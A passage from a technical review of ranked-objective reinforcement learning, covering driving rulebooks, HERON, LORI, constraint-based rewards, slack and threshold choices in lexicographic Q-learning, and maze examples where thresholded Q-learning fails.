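If a designer leaves a rule off the list, the other rules can't make up for it. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns rules from the UK Highway Code into reward terms for a driving model. When training left out Rule 126, violations of the safe following distance rose from 5.9% to 8.0%, while compliance with the other rules hardly changed. Each rule mainly taught the behaviour it covered.

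The attainable level is probably the hardest item to look up, partly because it depends on the thresholds higher in the ranking. Policy C makes 20 deliveries an hour, but if safety must reach 0.95 and the robot may not mix policies, it can make at most 7, so a delivery threshold of 10 would be out of reach. An observation by Tercan and Prabhu suggests a way to find such conflicts. The designer treats the thresholds as constraints and trains with the first one, then with the first two, and so on until no policy meets them all. Five objectives take at most four such problems, but each requires a full training run, and a failed run may only mean that the algorithm learned badly.

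### Orders from law and engineering

In some fields, law and professional practice already set much of the order. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy wrote such an order down. A *rule* is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with priorities between them.

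Censi and colleagues advise designers to choose measures that still distinguish between outcomes after the car has broken the rule, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car must choose the least bad one. For a speed limit, the time spent above the limit is better than a yes-or-no answer. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

A rulebook, unlike a strict order, may leave some pairs of rules unranked. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-ranked rule. When each rule is ranked above or below every other, this is the ordinary lexicographic order.

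One of their examples has a car approaching an obstacle with four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second |
| c | no | yes | no | third |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

If the designer puts "not blocked" at the top and path length at the bottom but doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, path a is the worst and c is better than d, but b can't be compared with either. If the designer later ranks lane keeping above clearance, b becomes the best path; if clearance ranks higher, c does. In a similar test, the planner for nuTonomy's research car also followed the ranking, staying in its lane under one rulebook and crossing the boundary under the other.

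Leaving a pair unranked lets the designer state only the priorities that have some justification. The car must still choose a path, so someone must eventually supply the missing priorities. Censi and colleagues prove that three operations preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Merging can use a weighted sum, in which case the designer must again choose weights within a rank. In a lane-change test, the car's path depended on the constant that weighed turning against changing lanes near an intersection.

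Another test shows why an engineer may not be the right person to set the order. Two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead of a car moving at 9.5 m/s, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needs almost 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down. If the rulebook ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding collisions caused by others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities about safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate.

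However, the law may supply only part of the order. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. They considered all the priorities between groups open for discussion, except that human safety comes first.

Even with a complete order of rules, designers must still choose how to measure violations of each one. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 formal driving rules, offers two ways to measure insufficient clearance, by the worst single shortfall or by the sum of all shortfalls. A drive that comes 0.8 metres too close once is worse on the first measure than a drive that comes 0.2 metres too close ten times, but better on the second, because its shortfalls total 0.8 metres rather than 2.0 metres.

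To score a drive, Chang and colleagues give each rule the weight $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of lower-ranked rules, and add up the weights of the broken rules. In a complete order the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so one broken rule always outweighs all the lower ones together. This preserves the order for a single drive, on which the car either breaks a rule or doesn't, but averaging over many drives can violate it. With two rules, a car that breaks the higher one in 10 more drives out of 100 but the lower one in 30 fewer has the better average score.

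Rulebooks began as a planning tool, but *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a rulebook hierarchy to settle conflicts between traffic rules for a learning agent. In one example, a car is overtaking a long truck as it nears a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks only a short way ahead obeys every rule until the car reaches the sign, when it no longer has room to return to its lane. An agent with too short a horizon may therefore be unable to reach a level of compliance that is attainable in principle.

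### Orders from ranked signals

Many designers have no law to consult, only several measurements and an opinion about which of them matter most. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, turn such an opinion into a reward. Their method, HERON, has four steps:

1. The designer ranks the signals $z_1,\dots,z_n$, with the most important first.
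2. A starting policy produces a collection of trajectories, which are records of the agent's behaviour.
3. A decision tree compares the trajectories in pairs. If two trajectories differ on $z_1$ by more than a margin $\delta_1$, the better one wins. Otherwise the comparison moves on to $z_2$, and so on. The method discards pairs that tie on every signal.
4. A neural network learns a single reward $R$ that tends to be higher for winners than for losers, and a standard algorithm trains the policy on it.

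For a winner $\tau_w$ and a loser $\tau_u$, the network minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\tau_w)-R(\tau_u)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Designers can set the margins from the data without searching for thresholds. Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to the standard deviation of its signal in the collected data, and report that anything from zero to twice that value works well. If a signal is normally distributed, about 48% of random pairs differ by more than one standard deviation, so slightly over half of the comparisons pass to the next signal.

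But a standard deviation measures how much the data vary, which has little to do with the loss an owner would accept. Suppose the robot follows policy B, with a safety of 0.97, and the designer compares batches of shifts by the share of shifts without a collision. The standard deviation is about 1.7 percentage points for batches of 100 shifts and about 0.85 for batches of 400. By choosing the larger batches, the designer has halved the tolerated loss of safety, perhaps without noticing.

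The pairwise margins also allow preferences to be circular, as in the earlier example of policies within 0.03 of each other on safety. A single learned reward can't represent circular preferences, so the network learns a compromise. HERON's agent follows the ranking of signals only approximately, and a lower-ranked signal may outweigh a higher-ranked one.

In the main test, four agents controlled the traffic lights on a two-by-two grid, with reward signals such as queue length and waiting time. HERON scored higher than weighted sums whose weights shrank by a constant factor from one rank to the next. It also scored higher than training directly on the test score, which is a weighted sum of six signals. This suggests that ranked comparisons were easier to learn from, but it doesn't show that drivers would prefer the resulting traffic.

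The other results are more mixed:

- On a set of 5,000 programming problems, HERON solved 1.72% with one attempt and 10.19% with fifty, against 1.71% and 9.81% for the best baseline. This experiment also needed an extra scaling constant, which Bukharin and colleagues tuned.
- A language model trained with HERON won 64.6% of comparisons with its starting version on average, against 57.1% for the better of two weighted sums. HERON learned directly from preference pairs here, while the weighted sums used an older policy-gradient method, so the difference may owe something to the algorithm.
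- On four simulated robots with no obvious ranking of signals, HERON did at least as well as the weighted sum. On one of them the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, well within the noise.

### Orders and thresholds inferred from choices

People who can't state an order may still reveal one when they choose. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, start from a record of which option somebody preferred in each of many pairs. Their method, LORI, looks for a ranked list of reward functions that explains the choices, and it allows for mistakes. The probability that option x is significantly better than option y on reward $r_i$ is

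$$P(x\succ_i y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i)}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is the smallest difference that matters, and $\alpha_i$ is how consistent the chooser is. If neither option is significantly better on the first reward, the choice depends on the second, and so on.

Suppose a warehouse owner disregards differences in safety below 3 percentage points and differences in deliveries below one an hour, with $\alpha=2$ for both. Policy A is 2 points safer than B, but B makes three more deliveries an hour. Under the model, the owner counts the safety difference as significant with probability 0.12 and treats safety as a tie with probability 0.88. The owner counts the delivery difference as significant with probability 0.98, and so chooses B in about 86% of comparisons ($0.88 \times 0.98$). LORI fits the rewards, their order, the margins $\varepsilon_i$ and the consistencies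 $\alpha_i$ together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The record must include choices between options with similar scores. If the owner has only compared A with C, which differ by 9 points of safety, and always chose A, a margin of 1 point explains the choices about as well as a margin of 5. The inferred margins also have no physical unit when LORI learns the rewards from scratch, because multiplying $r_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ by ten and dividing $\alpha_i$ by ten leaves every probability unchanged. To get a slack in percentage points, the designer has to fix the safety measure beforehand.

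LORI returns an order whether or not the chooser has one. Hüyük and colleagues say they look for the most accurate ranked description without assuming that an exact one exists. With one reward and a margin of zero, their model becomes the standard single-reward model, so a designer can fit both the ranked and single-reward versions and check which better predicts choices left out of the fitting.

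Researchers have collected this kind of evidence for driving. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, gathered 92 traffic scenarios with several ways to drive through each one, and asked several annotators which they preferred. They used the answers to compare a rulebook, which experts had written without seeing the data, with models trained on the data. Chang and colleagues checked their own rules and priorities against a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories, and report that the two align well.

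A designer might also use such choices to revise an expert order, for example by swapping two rules that the annotators seem to rank the other way round. The designer should then hold out some of the choices for the final comparison, because swapping rules to fit a set of answers will improve the fit to those answers. The revision could also demote a legal requirement because the annotators did not care about it.

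Designers can also learn rules from demonstrations. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) learns rules that pair a condition with an expected action, such as stopping eventually when the car approaches a stop sign. Because all its demonstrations show correct driving, a useless rule such as "stay below 300 km/h" fits them perfectly. The framework adds penalties during learning to compensate for the lack of bad examples.

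Language models can draft numerical rules too. In *SVBRD-LLM* (2025), GPT-5 analysed vehicle trajectories from an intersection in Austin, Texas, and proposed 26 rules, 16 of them numerical. The library of verified rules contains 20. The rules are meant to tell automated vehicles from human-driven ones, so their numbers would need care as training thresholds. One rule concerns jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, whose standard deviation was 0.65 m/s³ for automated vehicles and 1.22 m/s³ for human drivers. These figures describe how smoothly the vehicles drove in Austin, so a designer would still need to find out how smooth a ride passengers need.

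### Limits in physical units

If a designer has to supply numbers anyway, it helps if an engineer can recognise them. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, remove the reward altogether and describe the task entirely as limits. Each limit $m$ has a function $g_m$ whose expected sum is at least zero when the agent meets the limit. The agent maximises

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t g_m(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

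This is a weighted sum, but the algorithm sets the weights $\lambda_m$ itself. At regular intervals, it raises the weight of every limit the agent is breaking and lowers the weight of every limit the agent meets with room to spare.

The test task was to make Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs and wheels, stand up from an arbitrary pose. The designers wrote these limits:

| Requirement | Limit |
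|---|---|
| Final pose | Each hip within 0.001 rad and each knee within 0.001 m of its target |
| Falling over | Probability 0 |
| Body touching the floor | Probability 0 |
| Leg swing | Hip speed of at most 2.0 rad/s |
| Tilt at the end | At most 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees from level |

In simulation, the limits on pose and falling were enough to make the robot stand up. Five hand-made rewards all failed. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work, and a determined engineer might try far more than five. The policy trained with all five kinds of limit got the real robot to stand up from all 19 starting poses without further training.

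The tests also show the effect of leaving out a limit. With limits only on pose, falling and floor contact, the hip joints reached 8.9 rad/s. Adding a limit on leg swing reduced this to 1.1 rad/s, and adding the tilt limit as well gave 1.7 rad/s. The designer had to know that fast legs are dangerous, but did not have to guess a weight for slowing them.

The designer must still know which limits are attainable. With the full set of limits, the robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit on such contact was zero. The robot can break a limit of zero but can't do better than it, so nothing pushes the limit's weight down. If some contact is unavoidable, the weight keeps growing and may eventually outweigh the other limits. The method doesn't rank the requirements, so it has no rule for which should give way. Two established constrained methods failed to learn the task with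 the same limits, so the choice of algorithm also mattered.

Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that limits suit some tasks poorly, such as walking as fast as possible, and they suggest combining limits with an ordinary reward for these tasks. For example, if the warehouse designer asked for a safety of at least 0.95 and at least 7 deliveries an hour, policy B would meet both limits, and an eighth delivery would earn the robot nothing more.

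### Three errors in one threshold

The effect of a wrong threshold depends on which policies exist. The outcomes below are for the original warehouse robot, with safety ranked above deliveries and no mixing of policies.

| Safety threshold | Policies that meet it | Choice | Shifts with a collision, per 1,000 | Deliveries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | none | A | 10 | 4 |
| Above 0.97, up to 0.99 | A | A | 10 | 4 |
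| Above 0.90, up to 0.97 | A and B | B | 30 | 7 |
| 0.90 or lower | A, B and C | C | 100 | 20 |

A small change in a threshold can cause a sudden jump in behavior, just as a small change in a weight can. Raising the safety threshold from 0.97 to 0.971 cuts deliveries from 7 an hour to 4. But with a threshold of 0.97, the designer knows before training that the robot's safety will be at least 0.97 if any policy can reach it. The designer can't work out a minimum safety level in this way from a weight of 178.

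**The threshold is above the attainable level.** Suppose the designer chose 0.995 because the robot reached it in a simulator with perfect sensors, but the best it can do in the real warehouse is 0.99. The robot uses policy A, and engineers then develop a new policy with a safety of 0.985 and 15 deliveries an hour. The owner would be delighted with the new policy, but the robot still uses A, because A is safer and neither policy reaches the threshold. Deliveries, battery life and smooth driving all rank below safety, so they are never compared. The training procedure reports no error, and the only visible symptom is that the robot is slow.

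**The threshold is too low.** With a threshold of 0.90, the robot uses policy C and has a collision in 100 shifts out of 1,000, compared with 30 under policy B. The designer may have meant 0.90 as a bare minimum, but the robot gets no credit for safety above the threshold, so it trades that safety for any gain in deliveries. If the robot can mix policies, its safety falls exactly to the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.92 raises deliveries from 11.1 to 16.4 an hour and adds 30 collisions per 1,000 shifts.

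**The scale of the reward changes later.** Suppose the safety reward is −1 for each collision, and the threshold is −0.05 per eight-hour shift. Policies A, B and C average −0.01, −0.03 and −0.10 per shift, so the robot uses B. The warehouse then moves to sixteen-hour shifts with the same risk per hour. The averages double, so B misses the threshold at −0.06 and the robot switches to A. With four-hour shifts instead, C would meet the threshold at −0.05 and the robot would switch to C. The robot and the owner's preferences haven't changed, but the threshold is too strict for sixteen-hour shifts and too lenient for four-hour ones. A threshold per hour would have avoided both errors.

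Changes to the training settings can have the same effect. If the reward is 1 for every safe step and γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a threshold of 95 is 95% of the maximum. If an engineer raises γ to 0.995 to make the robot more far-sighted, the highest possible return becomes 200, and the same threshold is less than half of the maximum.

A strict order without thresholds avoids this error because multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which of two policies has more of it. With HERON, the designer can adjust the margins by measuring the standard deviations again. Bukharin and colleagues tested this kind of robustness by changing the speed of the cars halfway through training on the traffic-light task. HERON still reached a high reward. The weighted sum was sensitive to the change unless it used a much smaller learning rate, which slowed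 learning and gave a worse result.

### Whether ranking needs less expertise than weighting

Bukharin and colleagues claim that people usually find it easier to rank signals than to weight them numerically. Their tuning experiment supports this for traffic lights. One version of HERON was given the three most important signals without their order, which left only six orders to try. An automatic search over weights could also find good policies but needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning rounds, partly because it had no information about which signals matter most. HERON still did better than weighted sums that used the same ranking.

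The experiment measured the effort of finding an order, with margins taken from the data, but a designer who needs to guarantee a certain level of safety can't take the threshold from a standard deviation. According to *LPPG-RL*, earlier policy-gradient methods for ranked objectives need thresholds that suit the scale of the rewards, and setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. *LPPG-RL* and others make much the same complaint about weights. *LPPG-RL* claims to avoid threshold tuning, but it still needs the order. So does *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which asks users to define the hierarchy carefully and evaluate whether it reflects their safety requirements.

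Ranking objectives instead of weighting them changes who can supply the knowledge. A safety officer who has never trained a robot can say that people come before parcels, and that three collisions in a hundred shifts are too many. Few safety officers could say whether the weight on safety should be 170 or 180. Someone who understands the training system is still needed to judge whether a threshold of 0.995 is attainable, and whether a new discount factor has changed the meaning of an old threshold.

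## Learning action values under a ranking

Once the designer has chosen an order and its numbers, the agent needs a training method that respects them. The older methods adapt *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimated action value for every state and action. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, Q-learning moves the entry for the chosen action $a$ towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

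$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an entry toward its target. The entries stop changing on average when each equals its expected target. This condition is the *Bellman equation*, and its solution gives the action values of the best policy.

When rewards are ranked, the update of a lower reward's Q-table has to leave out the actions that the higher rewards rule out. If a designer instead runs Q-learning separately for safety and delivery, a warehouse robot's delivery table will hold the values of a robot that ignores safety. Tercan and Prabhu note that learning each table independently leads to actions that are suboptimal for some of the objectives.

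### One table per reward

Skalse and colleagues' Lexicographic Q-Learning keeps one table $Q_i$ per reward and repeats three steps. The slack here applies to action values in a single state, so it has a separate symbol, δ.

1. The agent filters its actions. It starts with the set $\mathcal{A}_0(s)$ of all actions in the current state and goes through the rewards in order. At reward $i$ it keeps only the actions within δ of the best remaining one:

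$$\mathcal{A}_i(s)=\Big\{a\in\mathcal{A}_{i-1}(s)\ :\ Q_i(s,a)\ \ge\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{i-1}(s)}Q_i(s,a')-\delta\Big\}.$$

2. The agent picks at random among the actions that pass every filter. With a small and shrinking probability it picks from all the actions instead, so that it keeps exploring.
3. The agent updates every table. The target for reward $i$ is $r_i+\gamma_i\max Q_i(s',a')$, where the maximum covers only the actions in $\mathcal{A}_{i-1}(s')$, which have passed the filters of all higher rewards.

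Suppose that a state offers three actions with these values:

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 1 |
| Ahead | 9.9 | 5 |
| Right | 7 | 9 |

With a slack of 0, only left passes the first filter. With a slack of 0.2, left and ahead both pass, and the agent goes ahead because its value on the second reward is 5, compared with 1 for left. With a slack of 3, all three pass and the agent goes right. A threshold of 9.5 would clip the values on the first reward to 9.5, 9.5 and 7, so left and ahead would tie and the agent would again go ahead.

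The restricted maximum affects the values learned for states that lead to this one. Suppose the agent reaches this state by a move that gives no reward, with γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.2. The move's target for the second reward is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Ordinary Q-learning would use the value of 9 for going right and set the target at 8.91, but the agent will never collect that return because the filter excludes going right.

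The target for the first reward is still too high. It is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, calculated as if the agent will go left, although it will go ahead. The error is small in this state, but errors of this kind cause most of the failures described below.

Gábor and colleagues' algorithm of 1998 used thresholds. As Tercan and Prabhu describe it, each table holds clipped values,

$$\hat Q_i(s,a)=\min\Big(\tau_i,\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_i+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{i-1}(s')}\hat Q_i(s',a')\big]\Big),$$

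and the filter keeps the actions that tie for the highest clipped value. Skalse and colleagues treat this algorithm as their own with a slack of zero, which is accurate as long as no value reaches its threshold.

### The convergence theorem and exact ties

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues, under which this method converges to a lexicographically best policy, has five conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
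- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to end the run eventually.
- The learning rates shrink at a suitable speed while the agent keeps trying every action in every state.
- The slack satisfies

$$0<\delta<\min_{i,\,s,\,a\neq a'}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')\big|,$$

where $q_i$ stands for the true action values.

The theorem also covers *SARSA*, a variant of Q-learning whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one.

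The proof takes the tables in order of rank. The first table is learned by ordinary Q-learning, so its entries converge to the true values. Once they are accurate enough, the first filter keeps the right actions in every state and stops changing. From then on, learning the second table amounts to ordinary Q-learning in a smaller problem with only those actions, so it converges too. The same argument then applies to each later table in turn.

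Taken literally, the condition on the slack is far too strong. If two actions tie exactly on some reward, the smallest difference is zero, so no positive slack can be below it. If there are no ties, a slack below every difference leaves only one action after the first filter, so the lower rewards never affect the choice. The theorem would then cover only problems where training on the first reward alone would have been enough.

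A weaker condition is enough for the proof, which uses the stated condition to show that the filter eventually keeps the same actions as an exact filter applied to the true values. This also holds when actions tie, provided that the slack is positive and below the smallest *nonzero* difference. Skalse and colleagues do not state the condition this way, but they probably meant it, since they discuss tied actions elsewhere in the paper.

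Let $g$ be this smallest nonzero difference. The filter is reliable once every estimate is within

$$\tfrac12\min(\delta,\ g-\delta)$$

of its true value, because tied actions then differ by less than δ and all other pairs by more. The most forgiving choice is a slack of $g/2$, which tolerates errors of up to $g/4$. If $g$ is 0.1, a slack of 0.05 works as soon as the estimates are accurate to 0.025, while a slack of 0.001 requires an accuracy of 0.0005. A very small slack is therefore safe in theory but may need much longer training.

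The designer can't normally calculate $g/2$, because $g$ depends on the action values that training is supposed to find. One alternative is to start with a generous slack and shrink it. But if the slack shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the filter can exclude one of two tied actions forever. Skalse and colleagues expect that shrinking the slack very slowly avoids this, but they haven't proved it.

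They also suggest setting the slack as a proportion of the best action value, and used proportions between 0.1% and 5% in their experiments. The designer then doesn't need to know the scale of the reward, although the slack almost vanishes wherever the best value is close to zero. On a cart-balancing task, performance changed fairly gradually as they raised a fixed slack from 0 to 1.

Learning time seems to grow more slowly than the number of rewards, as it did on randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions.

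### What a larger slack can cost

With a slack larger than the theorem allows, the agent may give up δ at every step. The bound on the eventual loss for each of the top two rewards is the discounted total of these small losses:

$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Skalse and colleagues show with a one-state example that the loss can be this large. Action A gives a first reward of δ, action B gives 0, and both lead back to the same state. If δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an agent that always takes A gets a discounted return of 10. B has a value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, because the agent could take B once and A from then on. A slack of 0.1 therefore allows both actions. If B is better under the second reward, the agent takes B every time and gets a first-reward return of 0 instead of 10.

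The values 10 and 9.9 are the same as those for left and ahead in the table above. The designer therefore can't tell from the table whether going ahead loses 0.1 once or is the first of endless small losses that add up to 10.

The third reward has no such bound, because slack on the first reward allows extra actions, and one of them may be the best on the second reward but arbitrarily bad on the third.

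Wray and colleagues apply the same kind of filter to planning, where the designer has a model of the environment. Their method, *lexicographic value iteration*, computes values for one objective at a time and keeps only the actions within the slack for the next objective. To guarantee a total loss of at most $L$, the slack per decision must be $(1-\gamma)L$. With γ = 0.99, the warehouse robot's slack of 0.03 on safety becomes 0.0003 per decision. The filter would then reject a shortcut that reduces safety by 0.02 once, although the owner would have accepted it.

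Tercan and Prabhu say that the slacks for which Wray and colleagues proved convergence are usually too tight to express what users want. They add that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) observed the same problem in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*. Pineda and colleagues claimed that the algorithm can still be useful if the designer ignores the limits on slack, though it then has no guarantee.

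The state-dependent orders of Wray and colleagues make the computation harder. If the warehouse robot ranks deliveries above recharging except when its battery is nearly empty, the values under one order depend on what the robot does under the other. For example, the number of deliveries it can expect with a full battery depends on how long it will later spend at the charger. The planner therefore can't optimize one objective in every state before starting on the next, and has to alternate between the two groups of states. The designer must also know where to divide the states, so that the robot switches to recharging first while it still has enough power to reach the charger.

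### Why thresholds break the Bellman equation

Thresholds cause more trouble than small slacks. A threshold applies to the return of a whole run, but an action value covers only the rest of the run and assumes the best possible behaviour from the next step on. Either difference can make the filter keep or remove the wrong actions.

Take the robot with a limit of 0.05 expected collisions per eight-hour shift, where policies A, B and C average 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10. Suppose it chooses its speed anew each hour. The safety value of driving fast in the first hour combines one fast hour with seven cautious ones:

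$$0.0125+7\times0.00125\approx0.021.$$

This is well within the limit, so the fast speed passes the filter, and the robot then chooses it for its higher delivery reward. The same happens in every later hour, so the robot drives fast for the whole shift and averages 0.10 collisions, twice the limit.

The values in the safety table are correct for a robot that slows down afterwards, but this robot never does. In ordinary Q-learning, the trained agent takes the same action that the target uses, so the values describe its real behaviour. With a threshold, the safety target uses the safest next action, but the agent chooses its actual action using a lower-ranked reward. Tercan and Prabhu conclude that the Bellman equation does not hold for thresholded rankings, so thresholded Q-learning loses the guarantees of ordinary Q-learning.

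The other problem is that action values leave out the rewards already received. Tercan and Prabhu describe a driver who wants the most enjoyable trip within a fixed budget for tolls. Suppose the budget is 10 dollars and the driver has already spent 8. A plain road to the destination costs 1 dollar and a scenic one costs 5. The table counts only future tolls, so the filter compares the scenic road's 5 dollars with the full budget of 10 and accepts it. The trip then costs 13 dollars in total.

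Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2011) ran into this problem in *Empirical Evaluation Methods for Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. According to Tercan and Prabhu, they found that thresholded Q-learning clearly beat weighted sums when most of the good policies lay in concave parts of the Pareto front, which weighted sums can't reach. Weighted sums did better when rewards also arrived before the end of a run. Dornheim accordingly describes thresholded Q-learning as suitable only for finite runs in which the thresholded rewards are zero until the final state.

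A similar loss of memory affects the planning method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*, which works through ranked costs layer by layer. Some of these costs count only the worst single step of a route, such as the narrowest gap a robot must squeeze through. Suppose the next step costs 5, and the worst later step will cost either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The route's worst step will then cost 5 or 10, averaging 7.5. A Bellman-style rule that takes the larger of 5 and the expected later cost, also 5, gives only 5.

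The planner solves this by making the worst cost so far part of the state. But after a step that cost 5, further steps costing 5 or less don't raise the worst cost, so a policy that drives in circles forever ties with one that reaches the goal. The planner rules out such policies by limiting the number of steps.

Neural networks also make thresholds harder to use. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) trained a network to drive through intersections. Tercan and Prabhu report that Li and Czarnecki found a bias in the clipped update of Gábor and colleagues, which is especially harmful when a network estimates the values. Clipping could cause such a bias when targets are noisy. For example, if the true value equals the threshold of 9.5 and the targets are 9.3 and 9.7 equally often, the clipped targets average 9.4. The clipped method also relies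 on exact ties, which a network's outputs almost never produce. Li and Czarnecki therefore learned the unclipped values and filtered actions with a slack.

### Two mazes

Tercan and Prabhu show that thresholded Q-learning can fail even when the thresholded reward arrives only at the end. Their first maze has its goal two tiles above the start, with a bad tile in between. The direct route takes two steps, while a detour to the right takes four and avoids the bad tile. The agent receives the first reward only at the goal, and the second reward penalises bad tiles. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is.

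With a goal reward of 10, the true action values on the first reward are:

| Position and action | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start: up, across the bad tile | 9 | 5 |
| Start: right, into the detour | 7.29 | 1.25 |
| First tile of the detour: up | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| First tile of the detour: right, into the wall | 7.29 | 1.25 |
| Last tile of the detour: left, into the goal | 10 | 10 |
| Last tile of the detour: right, into the wall | 9 | 5 |

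The designer wants the agent to take the detour and reach the goal. At γ = 0.9, the filter accepts the detour only if the threshold is 7.29 or lower. But every other action in the table also reaches 7.29, including the two moves into the wall, which leave the agent in place. Staying in place and taking the detour are equally good under the second reward, since neither touches a bad tile, so the agent may never reach the goal. With a higher threshold, the agent walks across the bad tile. If γ is 1, every action in the table has a value of 10, and again nothing makes the agent reach the goal.

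A slack does no better. At γ = 0.9, the agent accepts the detour only if the slack is at least 9 − 7.29 = 1.71, but any slack of 1 or more also lets it stand still next to the goal. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a slack can allow the detour and prevent standing still only if γ is below about 0.62, whereas designers usually set γ close to 1.

Even a low γ is not enough. At γ = 0.5, a slack of 4 allows the detour, which loses 3.75 of return, and prevents the agent from standing still next to the goal, which loses 5. But it also allows standing still on the first tile of the detour, which loses only 1.25. At every γ, a slack large enough to allow the detour also allows standing still on that tile, because standing still there loses $\gamma^2(1-\gamma)R$, where $R$ is the goal reward, while the detour loses $(\gamma+\gamma^2)(1-\gamma)R$. Whether the agent gets past that tile depends on how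 it breaks ties.

In a second, longer maze, four rows of bad tiles lie between the start and the goal. The first and last rows carry a penalty of 5 and the middle two a penalty of 4. Avoiding any one row takes two extra steps. A sensible compromise is to avoid the two worse rows and cross the others, but Tercan and Prabhu show that neither a fixed threshold nor a fixed slack can produce it:

- **Threshold.** Action values rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. A threshold low enough to accept the first detour therefore accepts all the later ones too.
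- **Slack.** Detours close to the goal cost more, because their loss is discounted less. With γ = 0.9 and a goal reward of 10, avoiding the last row costs 1.71 and avoiding the row before it costs 1.39. A slack of 1.5 would make the agent avoid the row with the lower penalty and cross the one with the higher penalty.

Here, a threshold can also fail to guarantee the return it specifies. The direct route takes ten steps. A designer who would accept 14 steps could set the threshold at $10\times0.9^{13}\approx2.54$, which leaves four extra steps for the two worse rows. But the filter checks each detour as if the agent will go straight to the goal afterwards, so it accepts all four detours. If each detour adds two steps, the agent takes 18 steps and its return is about 1.67, below the threshold.

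To decide whether thresholded Q-learning is safe to try, the designer needs to know when each reward arrives and whether it pushes the agent to finish. Tercan and Prabhu sort the known results by these two properties.

| Thresholded reward | Last reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives only at the end | Pushes the agent to finish | Worked for Vamplew and colleagues; failed in a task with six objectives |
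| Arrives only at the end, without pushing the agent to finish | Any | Worked for Li and Czarnecki |
| Arrives along the way | Any | Failed for Vamplew and colleagues |
| Arrives only at the end and pushes the agent to finish | Does not push the agent to finish | Failed in the first maze |

Tercan and Prabhu stress that the successes are single case studies. In the task with six objectives, the agent walks down a binary tree to find a fruit with the right mix of six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning failed to find it, even though the task has the combination of rewards that worked for Vamplew and colleagues. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that the method may become less reliable as the number of objectives grows.

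### Attempts to repair the method

Tercan and Prabhu first tried to remove the optimism by switching to SARSA, so the values would reflect what the agent actually does next, but the policy oscillated constantly. SARSA is guaranteed to converge only if the agent eventually always takes the highest-valued action, whereas a thresholded agent deliberately takes actions with lower values on the first reward. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues avoids this conflict because its slack is so small that the agent eventually gives up nothing on the first reward.

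They then gave the last objective a threshold or slack too, and used the first objective to break any remaining ties. At the last tile of the detour in the small maze, left and right tie on bad tiles, so the first reward breaks the tie and the agent enters the goal. But the designer must now set two numbers that interact in complicated ways. The results were highly sensitive to both, and the agent still didn't solve the longer maze.

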